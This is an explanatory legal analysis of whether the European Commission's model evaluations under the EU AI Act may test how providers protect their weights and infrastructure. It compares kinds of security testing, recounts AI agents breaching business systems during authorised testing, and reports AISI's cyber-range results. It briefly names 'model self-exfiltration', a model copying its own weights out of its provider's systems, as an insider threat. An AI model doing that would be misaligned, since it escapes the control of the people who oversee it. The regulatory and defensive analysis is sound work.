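# Whether EU AI Act model evaluations can include security testing

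## The AI Act's rules on powerful models and the power to evaluate them

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for companies that offer AI in the European Union. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful AI models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure against theft and attack. Article 92 empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to evaluate models and to demand access to them for that purpose. The Act does not state anywhere that the Commission may use this power to test the protections required by Article 55.

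The silence leaves room for dispute because the text gives some support to both answers. Article 92 allows an evaluation to assess a provider's compliance with its "obligations under this Regulation", and the security duty is one of those obligations. But evaluations and demands for access both apply to a model, and the locks on a data centre, the engineers' accounts and the system that guards the company's encryption keys are not parts of a model in any ordinary sense. Security testing covers any examination of how well a provider protects its model and infrastructure, so the answer may also depend on the kind of testing. For example, someone could accept that the Commission can read a provider's security settings but doubt that it can send people to break in.

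### Models, providers and weights

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It becomes an "AI system" under the Act only when further components, such as a user interface, are added, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream products. Large models that generate text, images, audio or video are the standard example. The definition, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

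Within this group, the Act singles out models with systemic risk. To meet the legal definition, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once it passes a set threshold, which the European Commission can change. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking as examples of the large-scale harm at issue.

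The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The rules apply to providers wherever they are headquartered. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), for example, counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms in scope. A business that adapts someone else's model does not automatically take on all of a provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

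Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model. Many of a provider's safeguards are separate from the weights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions filtering, continuous monitoring and phased access, which a provider can apply when users access the model through its servers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, but further training can undo it. Neither the provider nor a regulator can recall a stolen copy.

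### The duty to protect the model

Article 55(1) gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and document and report serious incidents. Under point (d), they must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The article does not define an adequate level or prescribe particular controls.

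Recital 115 supplies some of the missing detail. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, providers should protect the model and its physical infrastructure, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". They should consider accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. To guard against these, they could secure model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for example through operational security measures, specific cybersecurity policies, adequate and established technical solutions, and "cyber and physical access controls".

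Most of the measures in the recital concern things other than the model's behaviour. An evaluator who only sent prompts to a model might learn something about whether users can get round its safety measures, but almost nothing about who can copy the weights or physically access the servers. However, the recital uses the word "could", and the measures are to fit "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", so a provider that chose different controls would not breach Article 55 for that reason alone.

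The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a more concrete account of adequate protection. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the safety and security chapter requires protection against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the model's life, and covers insider threats as well as cyber and physical security.

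The Code is voluntary. A provider can sign it and rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard (a European standard drawn up at the Commission's request) is published. Following such a standard would bring a presumption of conformity to the extent that the standard covers the duty. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A provider that declines to sign therefore has the same security duty but proves its security differently. Signatories can still be evaluated, since Article 92 makes no exception for them.

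### From questions to fines

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (copy at Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office are legally references to the Commission.

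Much of the Office's contact with providers is informal. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a preferred first tool and reserves the formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Articles 91 to 93 set out those powers, and Article 101 covers fines.

A request for information comes before an evaluation. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The Commission could obtain written security policies or the report of an earlier test this way, without an evaluation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests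 for information*.

If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, the Commission can turn to an evaluation under Article 92.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the point about complying with obligations refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of representatives, but not to Article 55. The Commission can still request mitigation measures for a systemic-risk model, but only where an Article 92 evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". On that wording, the Commission would normally need an evaluation before ordering a provider to repair weak security, unless it took the drastic step of restricting or withdrawing the model. A recital reproduced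 by Springlex (2024) suggests a looser reading, because it describes compliance with the obligations in general as enforceable through requests for appropriate measures. But a recital cannot override the article, so the omission of Article 55 makes the scope of Article 92 more important in practice.

As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds: infringing the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. Because refusing access is a separate ground, a provider with excellent security could still be fined for turning evaluators away, provided that the demand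 for access was lawful. Weak security could also lead to a fine as an infringement of Article 55, without any prior request under Article 93.

### Article 92, paragraph by paragraph

The dispute is about Article 92 of the AI Act, which has seven paragraphs. The account below follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, which marks no part of the article as amended.

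Paragraph 1 allows the AI Office, after consulting the Board, a body of representatives of the member states, to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" for either of two purposes. Under point (a), it may assess whether the provider complies with its obligations under the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Under point (b), which applies only to systemic-risk models, it may investigate systemic risks at EU level. Point (b) mentions in particular cases where the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, has issued a formal alert, but it requires neither an alert nor a prior request for information from the Commission.

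Paragraph 2 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The experts may come from the scientific panel or elsewhere, but they must meet the Act's criteria for panel members.

Under paragraph 3, the Commission may request access to the model for either purpose "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and it is how most business customers use a model. Source code is the human-readable text of a program. The paragraph does not mention weights or servers, but "further appropriate technical means and tools" is open-ended enough that people could argue over whether it includes them.

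Under paragraph 4, a request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. A provider can therefore check whether the request fits the Commission's stated purpose.

Paragraph 5 obliges the provider or its representative to comply, but it is untidily drafted. Its first sentence requires them to supply "the information requested", almost the same wording as in Article 91. Access is mentioned only in the next sentence, which covers who acts for a company. Article 101 removes most of the doubt about whether the provider must give access, because it makes failure to do so punishable.

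Paragraph 6 requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules, called implementing acts, on the arrangements and conditions for evaluations and on how it selects and involves experts. A committee of member-state representatives votes on these rules before the Commission adopts them.

Paragraph 7 allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting access to the model. The dialogue can cover the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks, and "other internal procedures and measures" it has taken to mitigate those risks. Security measures would easily fit that description. But the paragraph does not settle whether the Commission may later verify what the provider says in the dialogue.

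The words "cybersecurity" and "infrastructure" appear in none of the seven paragraphs.

### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties of providers of general-purpose models, including the security duty, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and its power to fine began. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the package was still under negotiation, that the delay did not directly affect these enforcement powers.

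Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take the steps needed to comply, under the transitional rule on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page. Until then, the Commission would have difficulty treating weak protection of such a model as an infringement. The exception matters less as providers replace their older models.

The European Commission issued the detailed rules that paragraph 6 calls for just before enforcement began. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day and entered into force on 10 August. Unlike Article 92 itself, it expressly lists model weights and hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission may demand access to.

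## Kinds of security testing and what each can show

The phrases "cyber testing" and "adversarial testing" cover three activities that people often confuse. The first is measuring whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, for example by telling it to break into a simulated company network. The second is jailbreaking, or using prompts to defeat a model's safeguards so that it helps with something it should refuse. The third is security testing, which checks whether an outsider or someone inside the company could steal the model's weights. The first two examine how a model behaves and fit easily within a model evaluation, so the legal dispute is only about security testing.

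The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats three security topics separately. It lists offensive hacking among the systemic risks that a provider must assess, places jailbreaks under the testing of safety measures, and gives the theft of model weights its own commitment and appendix.

The separation is not perfect. Recital 115 of the Act lists the circumvention of safety measures among the threats providers should consider, so a jailbreak could count as a security failure too. The Code's definition of insider threats also includes "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the provider's systems. A test of a model's hacking ability therefore gives a provider some idea of how strong its security needs to be, but does not test that security.

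### Six requests to one provider

In a fictional case, a provider sells access to a systemic-risk model in the EU. It keeps the weights encrypted on servers it rents in a US data centre. A key-management system holds the decryption keys, and serving software loads the weights into memory and answers customers' queries. The Commission wants to know how easily someone could steal the weights, and it considers six requests, each more intrusive than the one before. The legal doubts grow in roughly the same order.

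| No. | Request | Access the evaluators need | Risk to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports of past security tests | Documents only | None to the service, but a leaked report would help a thief |
| 2 | Configuration review of weight storage and access rights | Exported settings or read-only accounts, and interviews with engineers | Very low |
| 3 | Review of the source code for serving and key management | A copy of the code, or a supervised computer at the provider's office | None to the service, but a leak would expose the code |
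| 4 | Vulnerability scan of a copy of the system | A separate copy without real weights or customer data | Low, if the provider isolates the copy properly |
| 5 | Penetration test of the live system | A connection to the live system, agreed limits and often a test account | Moderate to high: crashes, locked accounts, exposure of real data |
| 6 | Unannounced red-team exercise including staff and premises | Consent from a few senior people, and no warning to the defenders | High: as for a penetration test, and staff may react as they would to a real attack |

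Reports of past tests are most useful when they detail what the testers could access, how long they had, what they found and when the provider fixed it. A favourable report shows that one team found little within the limits set for the test. Since the provider usually hires the team and sets those limits, the report may cover the customer website but not the systems that store the model's weights. Competent testers nearly always find some weaknesses, so a list of them does not by itself show that security is poor. A serious weakness that stayed open for a year is much worse, since it suggests that the provider knew about it and did nothing. That could also matter for a fine, which requires intent or negligence.

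In a configuration review, evaluators examine security settings, access rights and design without trying to break in. They might count the accounts that can read decrypted weights, check that each one needs a second proof of identity at login, and see whether copying a weight file sets off an alert. A bad result is strong evidence of weak protection. If 400 employees can download the weights, the Commission hardly needs a simulated attack to establish the weakness. A good result shows that the provider has chosen sensible controls, but not that they work. The software behind a control may contain a flaw, engineers may have found a way around the control, and a forgotten server will not appear in the settings that the provider hands over.

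In a source code review, experts read the programs that serve the model and manage the keys, looking for mistakes such as a key that ends up in a log file. They can find flaws that outside testers would be unlikely to find in a few weeks. A serious flaw is good evidence of weak protection if the reviewed code is the code that runs, which the evaluators need some way to confirm. The provider can only hand over code it has, and in a rented data centre much of the software may belong to the data centre's owner or its suppliers. A review that finds no flaws therefore covers little beyond the provider's own code.

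A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses, such as software that lacks a published security update. The tool lists the weaknesses without using them to break in, and running it on a copy of the system avoids disrupting customers. A long list of missing updates suggests poor maintenance, as long as the live system lacks the same updates. An empty list does not show that the system is secure, because a scan cannot detect dishonest staff or weaknesses that nobody has reported.

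A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system to find its weaknesses. The testers combine faults that look harmless on their own into a route to the target. If they reach the decryption keys, the provider can hardly deny that a route existed, though it may argue that they had unrealistic help, such as an employee's login. If they fail, the test shows only that this team could not reach the keys in the time allowed and under the rules set. In the example, the servers belong to another company, so the provider's consent alone may not authorise the test.

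A red-team exercise is an authorised simulation of a whole attack on an organisation, usually unannounced to its defenders. The attackers may try to deceive employees or enter a building as well as probe the network. The exercise tests whether anyone notices and reacts, which the milder requests mostly leave out. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two such exercises by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency's team got an initial foothold in both organisations, so a test that recorded only whether the attackers got in would not have distinguished them. The water-sector organisation quickly detected and isolated the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

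If a red team gets into an employee's laptop at the fictional provider and the security staff cut it off within the hour, the exercise may count in favour of adequate protection, even though the team broke in. If the team reaches the weights and nobody notices, the provider has failed at both prevention and detection. In either case, the exercise follows only a few routes, so it produces a less complete list of faults than a thorough penetration test.

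Intrusive requests do not make the milder ones unnecessary. For example, penetration testers who get in through one account do not learn how many other accounts would also have let them in, but a configuration review would show this.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to test

Providers that sign the Code agree to do some of this testing themselves. Under Commitment 6, a signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers that its security is meant to withstand. These attackers must include insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define the latter as attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial attack infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the target. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", and it is debatable whether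 these include foreign intelligence services.

For weights that the provider has not released, the protective measures listed in an appendix include a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encryption with at least 256-bit security, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and restricted physical access to data centres. The provider must also carry out background checks on people who could obtain access. A signatory can use different measures if they achieve the same objectives, but it must justify the change. A configuration review could check most of the listed measures one by one.

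The appendix also requires assurance that the measures meet the Security Goal. A signatory should arrange "frequent red-teaming" to validate its network and physical access controls. It should run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, on the public-facing parts of its systems. It should also periodically test the integrity of its personnel, and obtain regular independent security reviews if its own expertise is inadequate. The appendix qualifies the red-teaming, independent reviews and bug bounties with the phrase "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

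These provisions leave signatories some discretion. Neither Commitment 6 nor the appendix uses the term "penetration test", and the Code's glossary doesn't define red-teaming. A signatory could probably describe a two-week penetration test as red-teaming, although the reference to physical access suggests something broader. The Code doesn't specify how often "frequent" is, although it requires signatories to check at least every six months which people and software have authorised access to unreleased weights. A provider that considers its own experts good enough doesn't need outside reviewers.

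The reporting rules also leave gaps. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report containing all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks. On security, the signatory must describe the Security Goal, the protective measures and how the measures meet the goal. It must also include any available reports of independent external security reviews, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. No equivalent clause requires the findings of the provider's own red team. So if the fictional provider has signed the Code, the Commission may already have some of the material it would seek in the request for past reports, but perhaps not the most revealing parts.

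Commitment 6 exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. It also stops applying once the provider securely deletes the model's weights or publishes them, since it makes little sense to test the protection of weights that are already public.

A signatory to the Code has accepted that paperwork alone is not enough to validate security, so it would struggle to argue that simulated attacks are irrelevant to whether its protection is adequate. However, signing the Code does not settle whether the Commission may run its own tests.

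### What a single test leaves out

Any one security test covers only some of the ways to steal model weights. The standard catalogue of these is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 with RAND, a US research organisation. It identifies 38 meaningfully distinct attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could reach the weights, according to a summary of the same name from Irregular, a co-author's company. The RAND report also estimates which attackers could use each route, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, and defines five security levels to match.

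The 38 routes fall into nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. One category is running unauthorised code, which includes exploiting flaws, whether or not they have a fix. Another is compromising existing credentials, such as passwords. The vulnerability scan in the example covers only part of the first category, because it would find flaws with a published fix but miss unknown ones. It also would not show whether someone had stolen an engineer's password.

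The weights also exist in more than one place. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists at least five environments that RAND identified as needing protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation on a customer's premises. A penetration test of the fictional provider's serving system would cover public access. If the research team keeps another copy on different servers, a thief could steal that copy, and even an accurate test of the serving system would not reveal the risk. RAND concluded that strong security against one category of attack "does not protect an organization from others".

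A more recent RAND report extends the framework to "algorithmic insights", the know-how behind a model's design and training. It identifies 44 attack vectors and finds that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. Recital 115 mentions algorithms alongside weights, so a provider's security duty may extend to some of this knowledge, which tests of the weight store would not cover.

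The 2024 catalogue is still a useful list of routes, but its estimates of who could use them are probably more out of date, because AI agents can now do work that used to need a skilled team. An incident at Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, shows both how quickly agents can work and how much a test's findings depend on where testers look.

In October 2026, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security startup only months old. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Cathedral worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which authorises outside researchers to test the company's systems and report what they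 find. The agents got in through ordinary software for administration, sales, human resources and IT, and reached salary and job-offer information, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some that discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached source code, customer conversations or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, adds that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

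The case is weak evidence either way about the safety of Anthropic's weights. Access to a sales system does not establish a route to the weight store. But if Cathedral deliberately limited what its agents touched, the fact that they did not reach the weights does not show that they could not have. For the fictional provider, the main lesson is that a test can miss weaknesses outside its scope. The configuration review, code review, scan and penetration test all concentrate on the systems that hold and serve the weights, so only the red-team exercise would be likely to find a weakness in the software that handles job offers.

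### When the testers fail to get in

A failed attempt to break in is evidence that a provider's security is good, but often weak evidence. Testers usually have less time than attackers. Two testers working for two weeks put in four weeks of labour, while the ten professionals in the Code's definition would put in about 130 weeks of labour over three months. Testers also obey the law and the agreed rules. A state's intelligence service can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or save up flaws that nobody else knows about.

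A simple calculation shows how far the evidence goes. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a particular kind of attacker could steal the weights. Let *d* be the chance that the testers would find a way in if that attacker could. If the testers fail, the probability falls from *p* to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose that *p* is 50%. For criminals about as capable as the testers, *d* might be 60%, and a failed test would lower the probability to 29%. For a state attacker, *d* might be only 10%, and a failed test would lower the probability only to 47%. These figures for *d* are invented, but in general a failed test shows less the further the attacker's abilities exceed the testers'. A successful break-in is much more informative, because if the testers got in without special help, a stronger attacker could have too.

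Results also go out of date, even when the provider changes nothing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, demonstrated this in December 2026 with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run without human help. Someone who had tested the network with only the older model might have judged it secure.

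Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures for the two successful models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The non-state attacker described in the Code has up to €1 million, enough for several thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. That figure dates from July 2025, and the same budget now buys far more. Cheap runs could also help regulators by easing the shortage of qualified testers.

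Zero Energy tested models' hacking ability, not any provider's security, and its conditions limit what the results imply about real networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of these conditions. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. Its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and entirely on-premises, with no cloud identity services and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

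The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's staff cut off Cathedral's agents on the same day, but nobody was there to do so in Zero Energy. The goal was also narrower than theft. A run succeeded once the model gained administrative control of the research part of the network, whereas a weight thief would still have to decrypt the weights and copy very large files without setting off an alarm. However, AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

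The experiment does give a reason to doubt reviews done only on paper. AISI spent five months on the network and built it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture, and the design followed many recognised good practices. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, but the models found one. The configuration mistake was also still there when testing began. A reviewer who read only the design would have had little reason to expect either problem.

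### Live systems and copies

Testing the live system avoids doubts about whether the results apply to it, but it can cause outages. A probe may crash a fragile component, and repeated login attempts may lock out real users. Defenders who mistake the test for a real attack may disconnect servers that customers depend on. In a rented data centre, a mistake could also affect the landlord or its other tenants.

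Testers can reduce these risks by working during quiet hours, agreeing on a signal to stop and leaving fragile components alone. They can also try to take a dummy file placed beside the real weights, so that the weights never leave the provider's control. But each restriction gives the provider another reason to dismiss a bad result as unrealistic, or the Commission another reason to doubt a good one. For example, if testers are barred from touching the key-management system because a failure there would stop the whole service, they learn nothing directly about the component that matters most.

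A copy lets testers attack everything, but it may differ from the original. In Zero Energy, AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well with the software that simulated the network. The fictional provider's copy could have the same problem, so a weakness found there might not exist in the live system. It is more dangerous if the copy lacks a weakness that the live system has. Engineers who build a fresh copy for the Commission will probably install the latest updates and create only the accounts they need, while the live system may still have old accounts and forgotten temporary exceptions. To rely on a scan of the copy, the Commission would need a configuration review of the live system to confirm that the two match.

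## Whether evaluating a model includes checking how it is protected

The case for checking security in an evaluation combines Article 92 with Article 55. It has five premises:

1. Under Article 92(1)(a), the Commission may evaluate a model to assess whether the provider complies with its obligations under the Act.
2. The security duty in Article 55(1)(d) is one of those obligations.
3. The duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure.
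4. Documents alone may not show whether a provider has met the duty.
5. An evaluation of a model may extend to anything the obligation covers, including things that are not part of the model.

If all five premises are true, the Commission may examine how a provider protects its model and infrastructure. Most of the doubt is about the last premise, because Article 92 refers to evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a data centre is not a model. The other four premises also have limits.

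### The security duty and the evidence for it

Article 92(1)(a) refers to "obligations under this Regulation" without exceptions. When the drafters wanted to limit a power to particular articles, they named them, as in Article 93. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that checking security is an improper purpose for an evaluation. However, the security duty applies only to systemic-risk models, so the Commission cannot enforce it against providers of other models.

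The exact scope of the duty is less clear. In the example of the provider that rents servers in a US data centre, the weights are part of the model and the servers are part of its physical infrastructure. On a literal reading, the key-management software and the engineers' accounts are neither. But the provider must ensure protection *for* the model, and it cannot do that if it neglects the keys and accounts. Recital 115 supports this broader reading, since the measures it suggests include operational security and access controls. The duty is less certain for systems further removed from the weights. An attacker might get into the provider's network through a flaw in its recruitment software, but Article 55 probably does not cover every program the company uses.

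Documents are sometimes enough. If the provider's own records show that hundreds of people can download the weights, the Commission needs nothing more. Records that show no problems are weaker evidence, because a provider cannot report a weakness it does not know about. Article 92(1)(a) provides for evaluations when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.

### Whether "the model" includes what surrounds it

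The objection to the last premise has good support in the Act's text. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its wide range of abilities, which a server or an employee's password does not have.

The Act also distinguishes models from AI systems, and hardware seems to belong with the systems. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Commission guidelines under which all AI systems need hardware and software components to interact with their environment. Article 55(1)(d) mentions the physical infrastructure separately from the model. Those words would be unnecessary if "model" already included infrastructure, so their absence from Article 92 looks significant.

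On this view, a power's broad purpose does not expand what the power allows. For example, an official who is allowed to inspect a company's accounts to check that it pays its taxes is not therefore allowed to search the director's home for the same purpose, even if the search would be informative.

Supporters of security checks reply that the distinction between models and systems mainly divides responsibilities between companies that build models and companies that build products from them, and was hardly meant to settle who may inspect a server. They add that Article 55 refers to the infrastructure "of the model", so the drafters evidently thought of a model as having infrastructure.

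Article 92(3) also allows access to the model through technical means and tools, "including source code". The code that loads and runs a model is separate from its weights, so if access to a model can include that code, "model" in Article 92 means more than the weights. A provider could reply that source code is only a means of understanding the model, while security measures such as door locks reveal nothing about it. The implementing regulation lists hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission may demand, but it was adopted under Article 92 and cannot widen that article's scope, so it does not settle what "model" means.

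There are at least three ways to read "evaluations of the model". On a narrow reading, an evaluation covers the weights, the model's behaviour and the code that runs it. On a middle reading, it also covers the controls that directly guard the weights. On a broad reading, it covers everything that the provider must secure under Article 55(1)(d). The Commission can ask for reports of past tests under Article 91 whichever reading is right. For the other five example requests, the readings give different answers:

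| Request | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration review of weight storage and access rights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source code for serving and key management | Serving code only | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability scan of a copy | No | Yes, for the parts that guard the weights | Yes |
| Penetration test of the live system | No | Yes, for the parts that guard the weights | Yes |
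| Red-team exercise including staff and premises | No | Mostly no | Yes |

The table covers only what an evaluation may examine. Even if that includes the live system, the Commission may still lack the power to break into it.

The middle reading is easier to defend than the broad one. Weights exist only as files on particular machines, and finding out who can copy a file is close to examining the file. The broad reading would also include testing whether a receptionist lets a stranger into the building, which is an evaluation of the company. However, the middle reading is still hard to apply because the text does not specify which controls count as directly guarding the weights.

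### The meaning of "evaluation"

AI researchers generally use "evaluation" for tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Article 55(1)(a) uses the term in this way. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it requires providers to perform "model evaluation", including adversarial testing, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Cybersecurity is a separate duty under point (d). If "evaluation" means the same thing in Article 92, the Commission can do roughly what providers do under point (a), which does not include security testing.

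However, evaluations under Article 92(1)(a) must be able to serve other purposes. The Commission can use them for any general-purpose model, including models whose providers have no duty to evaluate them. It can also use them to assess compliance with any obligation, and some obligations have little to do with how a model behaves. For example, every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Evaluators could prompt the model to see whether it reproduces copyrighted books, but they could not learn from its answers whether the provider has a policy or follows it.

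This weakens the narrow reading but does not rule it out. Behavioural tests could still show whether a provider's documentation describes the model accurately, so the compliance ground would keep some use. But the comparison with Article 55(1)(a) is weaker than it appears, because the two provisions use similar words for different purposes.

All official language versions of EU legislation are equally authentic, and a difference between them can sometimes resolve an ambiguity. The German and French texts do not help much here, because each uses the same word in both articles (*Bewertung* in German, *évaluation* in French) and each makes the model the object of an Article 92 evaluation.

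Recital 164 is more helpful to the Commission. It describes evaluations, alongside requests for information, as a way for the AI Office to investigate possible infringements, and does not limit evaluations to infringements that show up in a model's behaviour. However, the Court of Justice has held, in cases that Pistillo cites, that a recital cannot override an article. Recital 164 can therefore support a broad meaning of "evaluation", but it cannot remove the word "model" from Article 92.

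The arrangement of the Commission's powers is also ambiguous. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists separate articles for requesting information, conducting evaluations and requesting measures, but none for inspections. The legislature may not have wanted the Commission to inspect providers, or it may have expected evaluations to serve the same purpose, since no other power in the section lets the Commission find out for itself what documents don't show.

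Legal scholarship has not resolved the matter. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. The commentary started with Chapter V, which contains Article 55, and further chapters are to follow. Article 92 is in Chapter IX. The general editor, Christoph Winter, said many of the most consequential of these provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

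### What would follow from a narrow reading

The Court of Justice interprets EU law by its purpose and context as well as its wording. When a provision has several possible meanings, it tends to prefer one that keeps the law effective. Supporters of security checks can therefore point to what a narrow reading would prevent the Commission from doing.

Suppose the fictional provider states that it encrypts its weights and that only 12 employees can decrypt them. Evaluators with access only to the model could not verify that number, however many prompts they sent. They could test the model's dangerous capabilities themselves, and so check the provider's work under points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1), but they could check the provider's security only by reading its documents.

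The same would be true of incident reporting, the duty in point (c), which weakens the argument a little. But that duty mostly consists of keeping records and sending reports, so documents are good evidence of whether a provider has met it. The security duty concerns the actual state of machines and accounts, which documents may describe inaccurately.

A provider can answer that the duty would still be enforceable, because the Commission can demand security information under Article 91 and fine a provider that gives incorrect answers or breaches Article 55. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that the first requests for information addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Given these powers, a court does not have to read the word "model" broadly to give Article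 55 effect. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access, which is a reason to interpret narrowly what access the provider must give.

The threat of a fine deters providers from lying to the Commission, but it does not prevent honest mistakes. The designers of the Zero Energy test network did not know about their own configuration error, and a provider unaware of such an error would unknowingly give the Commission a wrong answer.

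Supporters can also point to Article 93, under which the Commission normally needs an evaluation that raises serious concern before it can order a provider to fix weak security. If evaluations could not examine security, the Commission might be able to fine a provider for leaving its weights exposed but not order it to protect them, which would be a strange result.

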